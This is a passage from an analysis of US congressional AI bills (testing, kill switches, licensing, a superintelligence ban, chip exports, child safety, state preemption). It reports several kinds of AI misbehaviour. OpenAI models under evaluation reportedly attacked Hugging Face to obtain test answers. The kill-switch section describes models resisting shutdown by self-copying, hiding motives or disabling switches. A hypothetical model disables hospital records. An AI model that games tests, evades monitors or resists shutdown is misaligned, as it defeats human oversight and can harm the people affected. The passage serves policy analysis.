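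The test results are mainly for Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, and every year after that, the secretary must use them to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The recommendations must cover licensing. If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the programme must also propose options for preventing or managing it, and the bill mentions nationalisation as one. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This design makes more sense if Congress has failed to regulate frontier AI because it lacks evidence than if members already have enough evidence and disagree about what to do.

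Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is already regulation in practice and would certainly lead to more. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration already does some of this testing informally, and that he wants "a little more process around it". The bill probably would lead to more regulation, because it requires the secretary to recommend a permanent system, but people who want such a system will not see that as a fault. The lack of funding seems a more serious problem, because AI companies compete for the same testers and pay them well.

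Knapp, of the Alliance for Secure AI, has called the bill promising. As of June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action on it beyond its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September to ask for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The programme may also advance through a much broader AI draft from Sen. Blackburn's office, which covers children's safety online as well and has a title with section headings that match those of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

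### Kill switches

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would let the government turn off an AI model. Its backers include the AI Policy Network, a Washington advocacy group, and the Alliance for Secure AI (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed that same week that its models, while being tested on their hacking skills, attacked the start-up Hugging Face to get the test's answers (Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*).

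The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to systems built with computing power that would cost more than $100 million to rent at market prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut down the system, cut off its users or suspend suspicious accounts, and would have to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security within fifteen days.

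Under the bill, an incident occurs if a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control. An incident also occurs if a model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. These thresholds are far below the June draft's, and the first three kinds of incident require no casualties.

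The homeland security secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that an incident has occurred. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but must obey in the meantime. If the homeland security secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day.

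The secretary can issue an order only after an incident, and an alarming test result would not be enough, so the power is narrower than Politico's description of it as a power over models that the government considers too dangerous. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it is unclear whether it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which started in an evaluation. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models got out of their controlled environment, and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was a structured test. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the drafters probably finished it before they knew about the attack.

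Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when. The Lieu–Moran bill does specify who decides and what that person may order, but when they may do so is harder to determine. Models quite often pursue goals that nobody intended, so a secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find an incident to justify an order, and the company's product might be offline throughout its appeal. A court could enforce the requirement that an order be proportionate, but only after the order was issued.

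A kill switch might also fail. Semafor reports that models can resist shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have seen them try all three. The bill would still help in the most common case, where the model runs on servers that the company controls and staff can cut the power. It would do little about a model that has copied itself to outside servers, or one whose weights the developer has already published.

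Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave control of an AI kill switch with the company. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed that a bipartisan committee study superintelligence first. Kennedy answered that another study could cause more delay. His bill is meant for advanced models, so Paul's example is unlikely to apply unless the bill defines them loosely. The larger weakness is that a company would have to decide for itself, during an emergency, to turn off what may be its main source of income. It is unclear whether any advocacy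 group was involved in Kennedy's bill.

Some members are preparing for the next Congress. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported in December that Nathaniel Moran was starting a House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. The kill-switch proposals were still in committee at that point.

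### Licences

Under the Lieu–Moran bill, the government acts after something has gone wrong, whereas a licensing law would require a company to show that its model is safe enough before releasing it.

The 2023 framework from Blumenthal and Hawley would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them and grant or refuse licences. It also covered models for some sensitive uses, such as facial recognition. The Center for AI Policy's model bill of 2024 took much the same approach. But the senators never turned their licensing plan into a full bill, and on licensing their 2025 act provides only for recommendations from the energy secretary.

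In April 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent a narrower framework to the four senators writing the roadmap. It covered only models that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack, and left out present harms and loss of control. It again used the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Developers would have had to tell the government about large training runs and obtain a licence before release, and sellers of large amounts of computing power would have had to check who their customers were.

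In December 2024 the group and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill based on it, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. That Congress and Romney's Senate career ended about two weeks later, so the sponsors can hardly have expected the bill to pass. They presumably wanted to leave a text for others to use. There is little documentation of how much the advocates contributed to the bill.

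Altman's 2023 request for licensing made critics more suspicious that licences would protect large developers from smaller rivals. A high threshold partly addresses this concern because it exempts nearly every small firm. Altman has also changed position, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. It is therefore hard to argue that OpenAI still wants licences to keep out rivals.

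A better objection is that there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe enough, so an official might approve everything or delay useful products for months to avoid blame. Supporters can reply that a licensing office would have a strong reason to develop such tests, and that developers already make the same judgement at each release, with money at stake. That reply is stronger for biological weapons than for loss of control, because testers can at least measure whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon.

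### A pause and a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders's first proposal in this area was the data centre moratorium that he and Ocasio-Cortez put forward in March 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes both FLI's 2023 letter on a six-month pause and its 2025 statement on superintelligence. Material for a federal bill seldom quotes advocates so directly, but the quotations serve as justification and impose no duties.

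In September Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. His co-sponsor on the bill is Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has set rules and a review process. After the pause, companies would need federal approval to deploy other advanced systems, which amounts to a licensing regime. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody had built.

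The penalties include up to twenty years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which presumably means that the government would dissolve the company. The sponsors compare these with existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

Penalties like these require a clear definition, and the one in the Sanders bill may be too broad. The ban would cover a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would separately cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Hawley and Blumenthal define superintelligence more strictly, requiring a system to match people in most domains, work on its own for long periods and potentially be able to rewrite itself in ways that escape human control. On 3 September, the day Sanders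 announced his bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as AGI. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that such a model already meets the first part of the Sanders definition.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill when its sponsors unveiled the text on 23 September. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, they included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. The bill is the closest Congress has come to what ControlAI and MIRI ask for.

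Opponents mostly cite competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that a moratorium would make America lose its edge, because Chinese developers would carry on. Sanders replies that the US and Chinese governments could agree to stop together, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on nuclear arms. His bill would make such agreements official US policy.

The comparison is incomplete because the 1987 arms treaty bound both sides from the start and let each inspect the other, while the ban in this bill would bind American companies whether or not China agreed to one. Amodei has said that he would be open to a pause if it were verifiable and "truly global", but thinks that unlikely. Congress could write a pause that starts only when China accepts one. That would answer Johnson's objection, but such a pause might never begin. The disagreement about China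 is also partly about how dangerous the technology is. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone has a reason to stop first whatever China does, since winning the race would be no protection.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and even Democratic majorities will not give it sixty votes in the Senate. After the midterms, Sanders was still asking colleagues for a pause and a ban.

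### Chip exports and the defence bill

Fear of China weakens the case for a pause but strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, which many advocates also support. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and factories in Taiwan make them. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted their sale to China. Chips are easier to count and track than software, so controls on them might one day help verify an international agreement. According to Newsweek, Amodei argues that limiting chip exports and improving security at AI companies could slow China enough for democracies to move at a more careful pace.

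Chip controls have got further in the annual defence bill than any of the bills above. In October 2025 the Senate passed a version that included the GAIN AI Act, from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren. The act would have required chipmakers to offer their most advanced products to American buyers before selling them to China. ARI campaigned for it, while Nvidia and the White House opposed it. In December negotiators left it out of the final bill. Within days President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China one of its more powerful chips, the H200, if the US government got a quarter of the proceeds.

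Supporters tried again outside the defence bill, and in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act. The act would let Congress block particular chip sales, much as it can block arms sales. Nvidia argues that such limits push Chinese customers towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Supporters answer that Huawei cannot yet make enough good chips to fill the gap, so each American chip that China buys gives its developers more computing power for training. In December 2026 Slotkin was still calling for a ban on chip sales.

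National security explains part of this progress. It gives members who dislike regulation a reason to vote for controls, and it makes the defence bill a natural place to put them. But Romney's bill also used the language of national security, including the word "dominance" in its title, and it did not advance. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill gave a role to the Department of Energy, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, and it had not advanced by June 2026 either.

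Who pays for a measure probably matters more. Export controls rely on an office that has licensed sensitive exports for decades, and their cost falls mostly on chipmakers. Other large technology companies may even gain. Amazon and Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them an earlier claim on scarce chips. A testing or licensing law would put its costs on model developers and need a new programme or agency. Even for chips, the security argument was not enough once Nvidia and the president both objected. The final defence act of 2025 did keep limits on American investment in Chinese AI. It also required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, but this requirement put no duty on any AI company.

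## Bills on present harms and why some get further

In autumn 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced two AI bills about a month apart. Their testing bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, is still in committee. The GUARD Act would keep children away from AI companions, which are chatbots built to act like a friend or partner. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 in April 2026. Since the two bills have the same lead sponsors, the difference in their progress probably comes from their subjects, the duties they impose or the politics around them.

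### Counting the bills

The edition of 3 August 2026 of Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of AI measures in Congress, has 192 entries. A House bill and its Senate companion usually share one. The table sorts the entries by the main concern in Steptoe's summary and counts each entry once, under these rules:

- Catastrophic risk means mass-casualty misuse, loss of control, or safety at the developers of the most capable models.
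- A bill goes under children if it mainly protects minors, even if it also deals with fake images.
- Deepfakes means limits on fake images or voices of real people, and on fake election media.
- Work means job loss, retraining or the treatment of workers.
- "Other" takes in the rest, such as research funding, chip exports, military AI, copyright and rules that only require labels on AI-made content.

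| Main concern | Entries | Introduced only | Passed one chamber | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Children | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Deepfakes | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraud | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Work | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 138 | 131 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 192 | 181 | 10 | 1 |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, the eight catastrophic-risk entries include the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but leave out two bills on CAISI or a similar centre and three on protecting AI technology from theft or attack. Including those five would bring the total to thirteen, but none of them has had a floor vote.

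The only catastrophic-risk bill to pass either chamber is the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which the House passed in November 2025. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorists might use generative AI, but would place no requirements on AI companies. So neither chamber has passed a bill that imposes a safety duty on frontier developers.

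But most bills on present harms have not done well either. Of the 46 in the table, only three have passed even one chamber. All three are about deepfakes or children, and none of the 22 bills on fraud, discrimination and work has passed either chamber. Congress seems most comfortable with AI bills that require little of anyone outside government. Four of the seven "other" bills that passed a chamber would help small businesses use AI or deal with the federal agency that serves them.

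Steptoe's tracker covers only a selection of AI bills. Three of the eight catastrophic-risk bills, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, were less than two weeks old, judging by their bill numbers, and so had had little time to advance. The tracker also records no stage between introduction and passage, so it still lists the GUARD Act as "introduced" after a unanimous committee vote.

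Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Several may have come from one House Science Committee session, recorded in the committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. The committee approved a bill to set up a federal Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would do much the same work as CAISI. The delay in reaching the floor therefore affects several kinds of bills, including uncontroversial ones about federal data.

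That week the House took up one AI-related complaint, the cost of data centres to residents. On 15 September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that members were about to vote on a bill to shield residents from those costs, but that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. The House passed the bill the next day. The bill requires state utility regulators to consider a standard for charging data centres the full cost of new power, but does not require them to adopt it.

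### Four bills

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only enacted law in the tracker. It criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a victim reports it. Melania Trump and teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nudes of them campaigned for the bill. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. Federal prosecutors handle the crime, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal rule. Meta and Snap supported the bill. Digital-rights groups objected that platforms with two days to decide would delete lawful material to be safe, but persuaded very few members of Congress.

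The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly makes, shares or solicits them. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), victims would have ten years to sue and could win $150,000, or $250,000 if the images are connected with assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed one version in 2024 and passed the current one without objection in January 2026, soon after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of many real women. The House is holding the bill at its desk and has not voted on it, though it has nearly sixty co-sponsors there from both parties.

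Four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny its lead House sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a victory before a possible presidential run, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez has given the same explanation (DeFrank's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026)). These sources support the bill, and most are anonymous. But Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill very important but gave no timetable, and the lead Republican sponsor, Laurel Lee, said she had "growing concern" about the delay. In November Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol to ask for a vote (CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026)). The campaign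 group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House leaves in December without voting.

The GUARD Act would require much more of companies. Senator Hawley's office says in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the bill would ban AI companions for minors and make every chatbot disclose that it is not human. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexual conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves. K-12 Dive gives the maximum penalty as $100,000 per offence and notes that the bill would require age verification for all users. The ban makes this necessary, since a company can't exclude children without checking who is an adult. Age verification is also the main source of objections. Civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language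 too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age checks and blanket bans did not work for social media, and recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund.

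Congress has also not settled on one child-safety bill. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, which would give parents control of children's chatbot accounts (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*). In June the House passed a third, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It covers social media and games as well as chatbots, and would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms and to offer parental controls (Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). The House voted under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority, so the bill needed 256 votes and passed by a margin of eleven.

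Several senators call the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. They prefer the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give social media platforms a legal duty of care towards minors. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported in October that members in each chamber treat that duty as a red line. Blumenthal had just asked the Senate to pass the act by unanimous consent. Rand Paul objected, as he did to Kennedy's kill-switch bill.

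The fourth case is the AI Civil Rights Act, sponsored by Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, both Democrats. It is meant to protect people from biased algorithms in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Companies would need to have these algorithms independently evaluated for discrimination, and people could sue companies that violated their rights. Markey introduced the bill in 2024 and reintroduced it in 2025. It hasn't had a markup in either Congress.

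### What explains the difference

Sympathetic victims help a bill advance. Parents whose children had died or hurt themselves after using chatbots watched the committee vote on the GUARD Act, and Medill reported that Hawley shared testimony from families in the room. It would have been hard to vote no in front of them. Catastrophic-risk advocates have no equivalent, because most of the people they want to protect have not been harmed yet, and the victim of the best-known incident of 2026 was a start-up, Hugging Face.

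Victims of discrimination are harder to find. A rejected job applicant rarely learns that software made the decision, and may need statistics on thousands of other applicants to show that it was biased. Some victims have still come forward, such as Derek Mobley, who has sued the hiring software company Workday and says he was turned down for more than a hundred jobs he applied for through it. So having victims may be necessary for quick progress, but it is not enough.

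The narrowness of a bill's duties explains more about how far it gets. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to delete a specific image after a specific person complains, and the DEFIANCE Act imposes no direct duty on them. A member of Congress can understand either bill quickly and be fairly sure that it won't affect the rest of the economy. The AI Civil Rights Act would apply to banks, landlords, hospitals and employers in every district. The GUARD Act is in between, because it covers only chatbots but affects every adult who uses one. It has had a unanimous committee vote but no floor vote.

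By this measure, the catastrophic-risk bills should have a chance, because they apply to perhaps a dozen companies, far fewer than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. But their duties are open-ended. Nobody can say in advance exactly what a developer must do to keep a model under control, whereas a platform covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act can tell when it has deleted a photograph.

Existing enforcers matter less to a bill's progress than one might expect. The TAKE IT DOWN Act relies on the FTC and the courts, but so does the AI Civil Rights Act. An existing agency may make a bill cheaper and easier to draft without giving anyone a reason to schedule a vote on it.

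Industry opposition is harder to judge, because companies often support a popular bill in public while trying to change it. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found technology companies doing this in the states, where they seek wording that exempts some of their main products. They had little reason to do so with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, since large platforms already removed nonconsensual intimate images under their own rules. A frontier testing law would cost a few very rich companies a lot, which gives them a strong reason to hire lobbyists. But weak opposition can't fully explain why some bills get further, because the DEFIANCE Act has no obvious industry opponent and still can't get a House vote.

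Party politics and control of the agenda probably deserve more weight than the usual explanations give them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had a Republican sponsor in each chamber, and the president's wife campaigned for it. The DEFIANCE Act covers a very similar subject but has a Democratic sponsor whom Republican leaders would rather not help. The AI Civil Rights Act has no Republican lead sponsor, and in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to stop prioritising one of the bill's main concerns, policies that are neutral on paper but hurt some groups more than others.

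Committee assignments may also partly explain why Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act got further than their testing bill. Both senators sit on Judiciary, which took up the GUARD Act, while the testing bill went to Commerce. Commerce's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, has proposed a federal "sandbox" in which AI companies could try products under looser rules, so he is unlikely to move quickly on compulsory testing. Four or five bills are too few to separate these causes. A catastrophic-risk bill with a narrow duty, sponsored by the chair of the relevant committee, would be a better test, but Congress has not yet had one.

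### Three harms and the catastrophic-risk thresholds

Under the June draft, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it passes the threshold of fifty casualties or $1 billion and comes from a kind of model behaviour on the draft's list. Applying both conditions to three cases gives an idea of what each kind of bill would miss.

McQue reported that a girl in Colorado started using AI chatbots at thirteen and died by suicide within a year. One death is far below the draft's threshold of fifty. Many such deaths might together pass it, because the draft does not require a single incident, but they would probably still fail the second condition. A chatbot that encourages despair in conversation is not obviously a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control. The GUARD Act would apply if a company's chatbot had urged a child to self-harm, but it would do little for an adult who died in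 the same way. Its maximum fine of $100,000 per offence is 0.02% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large" under the draft.

Suppose people use an image generator to make sexual deepfakes of 10,000 women. Nobody dies, and humiliation is not damage to property. If every victim won $150,000 under the DEFIANCE Act, the awards would total $1.5 billion, but they would not count towards the threshold because they are compensation owed by the people who made the images. People also requested each image, so the model did not act without human involvement. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would require platforms to remove the images within two days of a complaint, and the DEFIANCE Act would let the women sue whichever users they could identify. Neither act clearly requires the developer to make the generator refuse such requests.

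For the third case, suppose a frontier model acting without human direction disables the records of forty hospitals, and sixty patients die or are seriously injured because treatment comes too late. This would meet both conditions, so the draft's duties would apply, but none of the four bills on present harms would.

Small changes to the hospital case can take it outside the definition. An attack that injured 45 people and cost $700 million would meet neither threshold, and the draft does not add the two together. If a criminal gang approved each step, the harm to patients would be the same, but the attack would no longer be one "with no meaningful human oversight". The gang could still be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law if caught.

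Even where the draft applies, it would not compensate the patients. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, might do so. It would let people sue developers and deployers for harm their AI systems cause, with no minimum number of casualties. It could cover the hospital case and the suicide, and perhaps the deepfakes. However, it would work mainly after the harm, and a developer could not pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe. Steptoe lists the bill as introduced only.

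### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many researchers on present harms think that catastrophic-risk advocates make their work harder. They argue that people already lose jobs, benefits and sometimes their liberty because of AI, and that those people are often poor or belong to minorities. Lawmakers have limited hearings, staff and floor time. When famous scientists warn that everyone might die, biased lending looks minor, even though it is real and the extinction is speculative. In these researchers' view, talk of runaway machines also draws attention away from the companies that choose to build and sell them. Executives can look responsible by signing a statement about extinction while they continue to oppose rules for the products they sell today.

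The University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, such as bias, or stressed its benefits. They then rated how concerned they were about various risks.

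The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they read. If the distraction argument is about how ordinary people divide their worry, this is fairly strong evidence against it, because the sample is large and Hoes and Gilardi committed to their analysis in advance.

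The experiments are much weaker evidence about Congress. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a committee that devotes its only markup of the month to one bill can't use it for another. The participants read a few headlines and answered immediately, whereas lawmakers have heard from lobbyists, donors and fellows for years. Critics most fear a shift in what gets funded, scheduled and drafted, which could happen without anyone becoming less concerned about discrimination.

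The bill count gives the critics little support. Congress has many more bills on present harms than on catastrophic risk, and the only one to become law addresses a present harm. Hawley and Blumenthal pursue both kinds, and Encode, which the critics might count among the distractions, lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. One could even argue that bills on present harms crowd out those on catastrophic risk. In August the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four child-safety bills while the testing bill waited in the same committee. But the count can't show what would have happened without the catastrophic-risk campaign. Bills on discrimination might have done better, although opposition from Republicans and employers seems enough to explain their failure. The critics' case is probably strongest for 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate and a civil-rights bill had a better chance of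 a hearing.

### The coalition letter of 16 September 2026

Some groups from the two sides now work together. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, in a letter that ARI (2026) published. The Senate was then negotiating a federal framework for AI, and the signatories set out what they considered the minimum:

- The government, not AI companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
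- Independent outsiders should have to evaluate and audit advanced models.
- Federal law should be a floor, so that states can add stricter rules.

The first demand goes further than the three state laws, which mostly let each company decide its own safety framework. The second goes further than the Illinois audit because the signatories also want more examination of the models themselves before deployment.

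The familiar catastrophic-risk advocates signed, including ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FLI and the Alliance for Secure AI. But more than half of the organisations that signed mainly do other work. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge work on consumer rights and technology policy, while Common Cause and Issue One work on democracy. Common Sense Media, Design It For Us and the Institute for Family Studies are best known on this subject for their work on children and families. All of them endorsed the statement that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

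Child safety is not among the three demands. Near the end, the signatories mention "additional child chatbot safety requirements" and whistleblower protections as measures that also deserve attention. A critic could see this as an example of crowding out, with children's groups lending their reputation to somebody else's priorities.

A more practical explanation is that bills on children already had their own route through Congress. Two chatbot bills had cleared committee unanimously, and a package had passed the House. The Tech Oversight Project, which signed the letter, had welcomed the GUARD Act's committee vote in April and urged the full Senate to act quickly (The Tech Oversight Project (2026)). Groups like this one therefore gave up little by leaving child safety out of the minimum. They also gained from the third demand, because a federal ceiling could threaten state laws on children's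 chatbots.

ControlAI and PauseAI did not sign the letter, and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, is listed only as an individual. This is unsurprising, since these groups want a halt rather than a standard. No trade union or major civil-rights organisation signed either, and the letter does not mention discrimination or jobs. The coalition therefore joins catastrophic-risk advocates with the present-harms campaigners who were already making progress in Congress, but not with those whose bills have stalled.

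## State-law preemption as the price of a federal bill

The coalition's demand for a federal floor conflicts with the single national rule that most large AI companies want from Congress. In 2025, 38 states enacted around 100 measures on AI, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025). A company that sells a model across the country has to keep track of them all, and a state as large as California can in effect set a rule for everyone. Congress can override many such laws at once.

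Three states have passed frontier AI laws, while Congress has passed none. Catastrophic-risk advocates can't repeal the state laws themselves, but they can help or hinder a federal bill that overrides them, which matters because a contested bill needs sixty votes in the Senate. So advocates and AI companies keep discussing the same trade, in which companies would accept federal safety duties and states would lose some of their power to regulate AI.

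"We can't preempt something with nothing," Representative Jay Obernolte said at a conference in February 2025, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Three months later he was defending a provision that would preempt state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place.

### The 2025 moratorium

House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with a few exceptions. The definitions, given in DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), would have covered even software that produces a score to influence somebody's decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law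 Preemption Report* (2025) warned that the ban could block many kinds of state law and leave nothing in their place. Congress has often overridden state law, but it has normally set a federal standard at the same time, as it did for food labels in 1990.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium by 29 votes to 24 on 14 May, after rejecting a Democratic amendment to remove it, according to Inside Global Tech. Eight days later the House passed the whole budget bill by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, then said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

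The budget bill was attractive because the Senate could pass it by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. But the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States that wanted part of a new $500 million for broadband would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, accepted this. Jason Van Beek, a Senate aide for two decades and now the Future of Life Institute's chief lobbyist, told Obsolete that the ruling shocked him.

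In the final version, a state that took any of the new money also risked its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband fund. Rural states would have found these terms hardest to refuse. Montana's share of the broadband money equaled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York.

Legislators in all fifty states, forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. The Republicans among them mattered most, because Senate Democrats needed four Republican votes to remove the provision. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders wrote to congressional leaders that Republican governors supported the budget bill but not a clause that took away their power to protect their citizens. Texas state senator Angela Paxton was also worried because her legislature had just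 passed AI-related protections for children and would not meet again for two years, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the Republicans who wanted the moratorium removed. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. The last exemption was meant for laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations.

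That evening, two LawAI lawyers pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) that under the new text, the exempted laws would survive only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law against AI imitations of singers falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden disproportionate. The exemption would probably have failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The free-market R Street Institute, where the idea of a moratorium seems to have started, defended the compromise in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, arguing that civil rights, consumer protection and other general laws would remain in force.

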